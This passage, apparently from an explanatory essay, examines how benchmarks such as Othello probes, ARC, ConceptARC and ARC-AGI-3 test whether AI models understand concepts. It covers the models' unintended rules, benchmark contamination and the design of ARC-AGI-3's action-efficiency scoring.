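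In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) came closest to the usual concept test, which changes the surface and keeps the rule. They trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. Before any rotation, the model's representations of the two boards seemed unrelated. After a single rotation at each layer, their similarity was 0.98, where 1 is identical and random representations reach 0.68. The model had therefore learned the same structure under both sets of names. But it had trained on 20 million games of each version, so the experiment doesn't show that it could recognise Othello under names it had never seen.

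I think the evidence favours the view that the model, at least when trained on random games, uses local rules to build its representation of the board. We can conclude much less from it about general-purpose language models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that there is some evidence of world models in transformers trained on narrow domains, but finds no strong evidence yet that large language models develop abstract ones.

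### Testing models without access to their insides

Some of this work extends to larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Gurnee and Tegmark in which linear probes recovered the locations of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2, a language model with public weights. Testers can probe and edit any such model, but they must first decide what to look for. This is easier for Othello, where each of the 64 squares has three possible states, than for a general model, because nobody has a complete list of what a general model might represent.

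Outside testers usually can't see the activations of closed models such as Claude or Gemini, and may not be able to retrain them. Vafa and colleagues therefore had to use prompts to test OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the orbit task in 2025. They supplied the planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, and asked for the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. The predictions were mostly poor. But a model that can use Newton's law could still fail to apply it to these unlabelled numbers. Retraining on many examples would have made this possibility easier to check.

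Tests that use only outputs are easier to apply to closed models. A tester can reach the same position by two different orders of moves, or replace some of the model's moves with other legal ones, and check whether its play stays consistent. In chess, this could help show whether a large model's illegal moves come from losing track of the board. Such tests have limits, however. The taxi model's routes suggested a broken map, and only access to its activations revealed that the map was sound.

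## Grid puzzles in ARC and ConceptARC: right answers from the wrong rule

Testers who can't see inside a model can still ask it to state the rule it is using. ARC, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019, suits this approach because the solver must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples.

Each puzzle has at least two example pairs, typically three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the output for a test grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell matches. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

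The grids below are invented, but the rule comes from a real puzzle.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green, grey, cyan (3 5 8) | grey (5) |
| Example 2 | red, red, magenta, red, red (2 2 6 2 2) | magenta (6) |
| Example 3 | orange, green, blue (7 3 1) | green (3) |
| Test | yellow, yellow, brown, yellow, yellow (4 4 9 4 4) | ? |

The intended rule is to output the middle colour, so the answer is brown. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule for the real puzzle. Its rule was to take the digits that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. That rule fits all three examples above and also gives brown. The two rules would give different answers on a test grid of green, cyan and grey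 (3 8 5), where the middle colour is cyan but the second-smallest digit is 5 (grey).

To keep the puzzles new to both developers and their systems, people wrote each one by hand and gave it its own logic, so a stored solution to one puzzle doesn't solve the next. Chollet also held out 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection from 2025 with two held-out sets of 120 puzzles each. Testers run commercial models on the semi-private set, so its puzzles pass through companies' servers and could leak. They keep the private set for final competition scoring.

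These precautions don't prevent a rule like Claude's, which a model can invent on the spot for a puzzle it has never seen.

### Sixteen concepts, thirty tests each

A solver that gets an ARC counting puzzle right may have used some regularity other than counting. Because every puzzle is unique, the benchmark has no organised set of further counting puzzles to check this. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, addressed the problem by writing ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 in all.

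The puzzles in a group look quite different from one another. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they are not. A solver that gets nearly all the puzzles in a group right is much more likely to have the concept than one that solves a single puzzle.

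Moskvichev and colleagues also made the puzzles easy for people, because many of the original ARC puzzles were so hard that they could hide real differences between machines. The table gives the 2023 results, averaged over the 16 concepts. Every solver had three guesses per test grid. The two programs had taken first and second place in a 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website.

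| Solver | Average | Range across concepts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% to 97% |
| First-place program | 51% | 23% to 77% |
| Second-place program | 28% | 3% to 57% |
| GPT-4, text only | 19% | 3% to 33% |

These scores are now out of date, but they support the case for easier puzzles. In the 2020 competition, the two programs had scored almost the same, at 21% and 19%.

Grouping puzzles by concept also has a limit, because a high score in a group is weaker evidence of what a system worked out for itself when a programmer has supplied more of its operations. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) restates the reasoning behind ConceptARC, that high scores across the variations of a concept indicate a robust understanding of it. But the first-place program solved 77% of the puzzles about extending a line to a boundary by searching through combinations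 of 142 grid operations that its author had written.

A wrong answer could also come from a person who plainly understood the concept. In one copying puzzle, someone copied the object to the right place but then deleted the original, so the answer received no credit.

### Judging the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues, a group that includes Moskvichev and Mitchell, returned to ConceptARC with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per test grid and had to give its rule in words along with its answer. The team compared the rules with those of the puzzles' designers and sorted them into three classes:

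- An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- An unintended rule fits the examples but uses something else.
- An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

The table shows which rules accompanied correct grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code. The human results cover only first guesses and come from the 2023 study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

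| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people on task completion, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

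The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the figure from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's, which is unlikely but can't be ruled out from the data. The 2023 study also collected rules only from people who had solved the puzzle, so nobody knows how often people found the right rule but made a mistake in the grid.

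Many unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about position, o3 looked for the largest digit, which worked because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both examples. Other rules used a rough substitute for the concept. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so extra grids from the same designer would not have exposed it. A tester would have to read the rule and then draw a stack in which the bottom shape fills most of its rectangle.

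Unintended rules that fit every example often failed on the test grid, which is some evidence that they are faults. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. It is still debatable whether an unintended rule is always a fault, because the digits were part of what the models saw, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might have used the same shortcuts.

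### When the model sees a picture

Beger and colleagues also gave the models the puzzles as images. The next table covers all the test grids, including those the models got wrong. The intended-rule figures for text are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
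| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and Gemini stated it four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models frequently misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Such errors affected 49% of o3's classifiable answers and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, compared with 29.2% when it could use image-processing software.

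The rules suggest that o3 lost some of its reasoning ability when it moved from text to pictures, falling from 57% to 40%, though some of that drop may also be due to misreading the examples. The grid scores alone would suggest that it lost most of its reasoning ability.

Completion scores are also misleading within the text results, where o3 led Claude by about 20 percentage points even though the two models found the intended rule equally often. Part of the gap arose because Claude made more mistakes in applying the rule, some of them only in formatting. The rest came from unintended rules, which o3 proposed about twice as often as Claude and which gave the right grid about half the time.

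Producing the output grid can be difficult in itself. On the counting puzzles, where the output is often a short row or column, o3 scored 80% in text and people scored 61%. On the clean-up puzzles, where the solver must remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble producing complex grids. But clean-up was also among the concepts with the most unintended rules, so copying errors are probably not the whole explanation.

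### How far to trust a stated rule

A model could produce a grid one way and then describe another. Tang raised the same doubt about the chess model, whose explanations nobody had checked. Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid the model gave alongside it and found that they matched in more than 92% of cases, whether the grid was right or wrong. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to how the model produced the grids, but it doesn't prove that the model used them, because a model that reached a grid by other means could still describe it accurately.

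The rules also varied between attempts. The team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, in text and without Python, and the rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall share of rules in each class varied much less between runs. A single unintended rule is weak evidence about whether a model has the concept, since the model might have given the intended rule on another attempt.

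Classifying rules also takes judgement. When four people independently classified 192 of them, pairs agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. This agreement is high enough to support a gap as large as the one between o3 and people, but not a difference of a few points between two models.

ConceptARC has also been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on its puzzles, which would tend to raise the grid scores. Such training explains the unintended rules less easily, because a model that had memorised the designers' solution would probably not sort digits.

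### Replacing the digits with symbols

Because of the number of digit-based rules, Beger and colleagues tested the effect of changing how the puzzles looked while keeping their rules the same. They replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles of both ARC collections with symbols such as "!" and "&", and changed nothing else. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version, at medium reasoning effort.

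| Puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on the first collection and a third on the second. Beger and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the digits, meaning it had adapted too closely to the format of its training examples.

At least two other explanations are possible. Digits are common in the tables and code that models train on, so a model may handle a grid of digits better than a grid of punctuation marks even if it has never seen ARC. GPT-5.2 may also have memorised some of the solutions in digit form, because the puzzles were public. Changing which digit stands for which colour would help test these explanations, since the grids would still consist of digits but would no longer match ARC's encoding or any memorised solution.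 If the score stayed high, the unfamiliar symbols would be the likely cause of the original drop.

Even with symbols in place of the usual digits, the model still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so most of its skill there didn't depend on the digits.

### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and its competitions, believes that models now benefit from heavy exposure to ARC-style puzzles. Its best-known evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's instructions didn't mention ARC or colours, and the grids contained only digits. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. ARC Prize (2025) concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model.

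The model had almost certainly learned the colour code. If it had picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits correctly, and magenta isn't an obvious choice for 6.

But a model could have learned the code from a few web pages, without much training on puzzles, because research papers on ARC print the list of colours. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles would know it too. In terms of the likelihood ratios used earlier, the remark is therefore strong evidence that Gemini 3 had encountered ARC in training, but almost no evidence about how much it had trained on such puzzles. Knowing the code doesn't directly help a model find a rule, because the colours are arbitrary.

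Exposure to ARC isn't improper in itself, since the organisers publish 400 training puzzles so that solvers can learn the format. ARC Prize admits that it can't tell whether the developers overfitted on purpose or how much the overfitting helps the models. Beger's symbol test is better evidence of how much it helps, because it at least measures a change in the score.

### Practising on lookalikes

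The general argument is more persuasive than the colour-code example. Chollet and colleagues point out that a private set protects against memorised answers, but much less against practice on similar puzzles. If the public and private puzzles come from similar designers and use the same ideas, a developer can generate huge numbers of new puzzles from those ideas. A hidden puzzle may then be new in its details but close to many that the system has practised.

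A concept test can become a completion test this way without any leak, much as KinGPT's training let it solve new chess puzzles. By Chollet's 2019 definition, the same score is less impressive because the system has more experience and needs less generalisation to reach it.

Chollet and colleagues write that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know, provided they have broad knowledge of the field. They count this as real progress, not mere memorisation. But they object that a high score may depend on that knowledge, when ARC was meant to measure how well a system copes without it.

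NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, made heavy use of generated puzzles and trained its model further on each test puzzle's examples before answering. Even with this practice on similar puzzles, it scored only 24.03% on the private set, under tight computing limits.

### From 24% to 91%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose very quickly over the following year. The table includes earlier results on ARC-AGI-1, which has easier puzzles.

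| Date | System | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, hidden | 21% |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | About 54% |
| December 2024 | Pre-release o3, high effort | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 88% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2, verified by ARC Prize | 37.6% |
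| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2, verified by ARC Prize | 54% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

The commercial models and the competition entries worked under different conditions. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. NVARC spent $0.20 per puzzle.

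Harnesses of this type work by refinement: they propose a solution, check it and try to improve it. Several ARC systems check their solutions against the example pairs. This removes incorrect rules, which made up about 14% of o3's answers on the text version of ConceptARC. It can't remove unintended rules, which made up about 29%, because they fit the examples too. Refinement can therefore raise a completion score considerably without fixing the problem that Beger and colleagues found.

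Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored the 91.25%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), three other teams also passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set for the private set. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system worked offline on hidden puzzles. It therefore couldn't look up answers or pass the puzzles to a commercial model during the test.

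For every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, at least two of the two to ten people who tried it succeeded. An individual would probably score below 100%. People averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

### What a known method adds

Chen's score shows that a system can now solve most new puzzles of this kind. Whether the score is evidence that the system grasps concepts depends on what the system had learned or been given before the test. Some lower-scoring systems show how much the method matters.

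CompressARC, a very small neural network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but contamination and practice on similar puzzles can't explain them.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, with the help of built-in detectors for basic patterns. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to the 12.64% that the third-placed team of 2025 scored on the private set with a heavily trained neural network, though the comparison is rough because the sets differ. Anyone can read AlexNot's programs to see whether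 it solved a puzzle by finding the middle cell or by sorting digits, whereas a tester would have to infer the neural network's method from its answers.

Faisal reports that the 2026 winning solutions are open source, so researchers could run similar checks on the system that scored 91.25%. They could retrain it without any generated puzzles and see how far the score falls. They could also run it on ConceptARC, where a system that has the concept of "inside" should solve nearly all 30 test grids for that concept, and then add grids on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

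## ARC-AGI-3: scoring how quickly an unknown game is learned

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, makes players gather their own evidence by trying things out, whereas an ARC grid puzzle shows all its examples at the start. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its 135 turn-based games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". A player has to find out what each button does and what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many levels the player finishes and on action efficiency, meaning how few moves it needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

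Counting moves puts part of Chollet's definition of intelligence into practice, because it measures how much experience a player needs during the test.

### What the player gets

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how its replies work. Each game has a four-character code, such as ka59, because a descriptive name could hint at the goal.

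In ls20, one of the first games ARC Prize published, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches another object, then bring it to that object. The final level also hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings, as *Memento 3* (2026) describes.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. These later levels test whether a player has learned rules that apply in each new layout, because a player who has only found a winning sequence of moves has to start again.

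The designers tried to limit the necessary background knowledge to objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

### Ruling out memory and luck

The designers also wanted each game to differ enough from the others that a player couldn't reuse a solution. They considered two games too similar if they could find a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

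This test catches only close copies. Suppose each game needs a 200-line program. The pair fails only if 200 lines are enough for both games together, so two games that share half their logic would pass, because together they need about 300 lines. The designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but the paper doesn't describe a similar measurement for that.

The 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview was a contest that scored agents on three held-out games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that players could beat some of the preview games by random search. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. It cleared 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. Because ARC Prize counts moves, an agent could clear fewer levels than another and still score higher. GuidedRandomAgent cleared 11 levels in 39,881 actions and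 scored 2.24%, while Fluxonian, which used a language model, cleared five levels in 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%.

For the full benchmark, the designers had programs press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs win no level after the first. They also mapped the positions a player can reach in each level and estimated the chance that random play would win, which could be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The limit is looser for first levels, and random play has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning the first level of ls20. These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for progress beyond the first level, but they do less to rule out progress based on a wrong theory that happens to produce the right moves.

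The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and held out the other 110. It uses 55 of those to test commercial models and keeps 55 for its competition. The held-out games are harder and deliberately share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on games similar to the public set should help less than it did with the earlier ARC collections.

ARC Prize does not report public-game scores on its official leaderboard. To show that a high score doesn't require learning the games, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. A lower score on the held-out games is also hard to interpret, because those games are both less familiar and more difficult, as were the unusual chess boards that Pleiss and colleagues used.

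### From moves to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each finished level, it divides the human baseline $h$ by the agent's number of actions $a$, squares the result, and allows a maximum of 1.15:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An unfinished level scores 0. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game score can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

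The technical paper is inconsistent about the cap on a level's score. Its formula applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also set the maximum at 115%. *OPINE-World* (2026) confirms this by recomputing the totals of seven systems with the cap applied after squaring, and all seven match the published totals. An agent therefore reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer moves than the human baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

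Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes the first two in 10 and 40 actions. (Real games have at least six levels, although the paper's formula also assumes five.)

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | Not reached | 0 | 4 | 0 |
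| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 1.5 |

The agent completed two of the five levels, or 40%, but its game score is 1.5/15, or 10%. Even at top speed, it could have earned only 3/15, or 20%, from those two levels. *Witness* (2026) points out that the two caps allow speed on one level to make up for slowness on another, but not for failing to finish a level.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise brute force. Without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many moves as people would still earn half the credit. But squaring can rank agents oddly. In the same five-level game, an agent that finishes every level at half the human pace scores 25%, while one that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%, although it never had to learn whatever the last two levels added. The first agent probably learned more of the game's rules.

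The rules also changed around the launch, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize added squaring and weighting on 9 March 2026. On 14 April, it changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median one, raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15, and released new versions of 15 public games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the baselines for those 15 games rose by an average of 15.8%. For an agent slower than people, a rise of that size increases a level score by about a third, so comparisons between scores from before and after that date need care.

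### How people did

ARC Prize set the baselines by testing more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. For every level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finished. The baseline therefore reflects only the people who finished a level and does not measure how many failed.

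Many did fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, which are meant to be the easier ones.

| Game | Levels | Plays | Plays that finished the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 183 | 342 | 145 |

People finished the game in 42% of plays. The launch announcement's claim that "Humans score 100%" means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize guaranteed this by revising or dropping any game that didn't meet the standard.

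How far people got before they were stuck also varied by game. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players cleared six or more of the nine levels, so most had learned a good deal before they stopped. In ka59, five of the ten players cleared at least five levels and the other five cleared one or none. Even if all ten had matched the human baseline on every level they cleared, their average score would have been 44%.

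The 42% could be too high as an estimate of what people can do, because ARC Prize excluded people who made little effort and did not count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. It could also be too low, because testers asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and some would probably have finished with more time.

A LessWrong user, momom2, objects that ARC Prize chose its measure so that people would score 100% and models almost nothing, and that the result is "close to a binary metric". The objection about the human score is fair, because a reader could easily mistake 100% for the average human score. The second objection is too strong, because the formula gives 25% for taking twice as many moves as people and 1% for taking ten times as many. But the cap hides how far a player exceeds the human baseline.

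### Solved the level, didn't learn the game

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers two later models: GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 62.7% in the standard harness, but the replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still show in detail how a model can win a level without learning its rules.

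The scores of 0.43% and 0.18% are too close to say which model learns better. Finishing the first level of one six-level game at the human pace adds about 0.09 percentage points to the average over 55 games, so doing so in three games would account for the difference.

ARC Prize therefore examined 160 replays from the public games, along with the models' reasoning. Its staff wrote out the correct strategy for each game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare each model's reasoning with that strategy and look for types of failure. People checked the findings by hand. The study describes three types of failure.

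In the most common failure, the model observed something correctly but didn't turn it into a useful theory of the game. In cd82, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew that one action rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another action apply the paint. It never worked out what the rotation was for or combined the two actions into a plan, so it scored 0%, the same as a model that never noticed the rotation.

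The second type was a misleading comparison with a known game. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, and the models also tried to explain unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and CoinRun. They then used moves to test for features the games didn't have. Gemini had made a similar mistake in Pokémon when it looked for an item that existed only in the remakes. Keeping games off the web stops a model from recalling their solutions, but the model can still mistake them for games it knows.

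ARC Prize calls the third type "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game". Its clearest example is Opus 4.7's run on ka59.

The first level has two characters and two target outlines. Opus recognised this layout but wrongly theorised that clicking would teleport the character it was controlling. GPT-5.5 noticed that the player could switch to the second character, but never managed to use the idea. Opus still finished level 1 in 37 actions, because the level was easy enough to win with moves based on the wrong theory.

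Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus kept its earlier theory and made it more specific, deciding that it had to click each target to fill it. This didn't work, but Opus never reconsidered what a click did, and it made no further progress.

Winning level 1 was therefore poor evidence that Opus understood the game, because the false theory also led to a win, just as running right did in CoinRun. Only the result on level 2 could distinguish the false theory from the correct one.

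The lucky win added little to Opus's score under the scoring rules. Opus finished one of the seven levels (14%) but scored only 2.04% on the game. That score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for level 1, so Opus needed only about a third more actions than the median successful player, a fairly competent performance on that level alone.

Three of the ten people who played ka59 didn't clear the first level, and two more cleared only that one. We don't know whether they had a false theory, ran out of time or lost interest, so failing level 2 doesn't show that a player, human or model, is unable to learn the rule.

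In ar25, Opus worked out by step 4 that movement was mirrored, and it cleared the first level. In level 2 it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began to invent rules about punching holes. Its game score was 0.15%, which implies that it took about four times the human baseline on level 1. The run with the false theory scored more than ten times as much, although Opus understood more in ar25.

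GPT-5.5 had a different problem, according to ARC Prize. It generated more ideas, including correct ones, but rarely settled on one long enough to make a plan. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

The study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often. It doesn't count each type of failure or report how often the human checkers disagreed with the coding agents. The agents were also given the correct strategy and told to look for failures, which could have led them to overstate the importance of an ordinary wrong guess. GPT-5.5's standard runs didn't include its reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain itself. Those explanations may not describe how the model played in its officially scored runs.

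### What counting moves measures

Action efficiency counts the moves a player spends finding out the rules together with those spent carrying out a plan. Suppose the median person finishes a level in 30 moves. One agent explores for 20 moves and then wins in 20 more, while another explores for 5 and then wins in 35. Both need 40 moves and score 56%, although the second learned the rules much faster and the first planned much better.

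*Memento 3* notes that resetting a level counts as an action, but building a model of the game and running it between moves doesn't. An agent with a code interpreter can write a small simulation of the game, try thousands of routes in it and then make a single real move. People in the study had no such tools. Their sessions lasted 90 minutes and paid $5 for each game they finished, regardless of the number of moves, so they had a reason to save time but little reason to save moves. A more patient person would probably have avoided some of the moves in the human baseline.

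A model that uses fewer moves than people needs less interaction with the game, but it doesn't necessarily understand the game sooner, because the score doesn't count thinking time. The score still reflects understanding. Planning with a simulation that has the wrong rules leads to the wrong moves, so a player who finishes several new levels efficiently must have got most of the relevant rules right.

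Caution can save moves but also reduce learning. Spending ten extra moves in level 1 of ka59 to find out what a click did would have lowered Opus's game score by about 0.8 percentage points, while finishing level 2 at the human pace would have added 7.1. The weighting therefore rewards early experiments that help with later levels, although neither models nor people were told about it.

A slow start can reduce an agent's score to zero. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops official runs once an agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would score less than 4% on the level. But the levels come in order, so an agent that runs out of moves on level 1 never reaches the rest. In the five-level example, an agent that took six times the baseline on level 1 but then learned the game well enough to match people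 on the other four would score 94% without the limit and 0% with it.

The number of moves also seems to matter less than ARC Prize expected. The foundation had predicted that even models able to finish the games would need many more moves than people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes a more "binary-like" pattern, in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. This partly supports momom2's complaint, because if models either fail a level or finish it at roughly the human pace, the score is close to a weighted count of finished levels.

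Because of the cap, the number of actions an agent takes has little effect on scores near the top of the scale. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports two agents that both scored 100% on the public games, one in 6,641 actions and the other in 7,766. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that even an agent that finished only 143 of the 183 public levels earned the maximum on 62% of them.

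Lehmann and colleagues also checked whether agents that predicted a game accurately also played it better. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in four set-ups, one of which repaired the agent's written model of the game whenever a prediction failed. This set-up predicted the next screen much more accurately than the others, and it used the fewest moves relative to people on the levels it finished. But it finished 162 levels, compared with 166 for the best set-up. A player that knows what each action does can still fail if it hasn't worked out the goal. However, each set-up had only one run, and the repairing one hit its limit on model calls in five games, so the small difference in levels is weak evidence.

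A low score may also reflect trouble reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games that replace the grids with short strings. People needed fewer moves than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. This suggests that part of the models' difficulty was visual, although the text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial logic exactly and may also have been harder for people.

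Testers could tell some of these explanations apart by making small additions to the games. They could let a player repeat a level it has just won, which would show roughly how many moves it needs once it knows the rules. They could also pause after level 1 of ka59 and ask the player what a click will do in a new position. Opus would presumably have predicted a teleport, revealing its mistake before it lost level 2.

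## ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026: the model, its harness and what was learned

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 100% in November. The models improved greatly, but ARC Prize also changed how it tests them, and since September it has reported some models' scores under two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the provider adapter uses the memory features a company has built for its own models.

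| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

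Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It appears to list each model's best score, so the adapter figures for Fable 5.2 and Carbon are inferences. Faisal gives the standard scores from October onwards.

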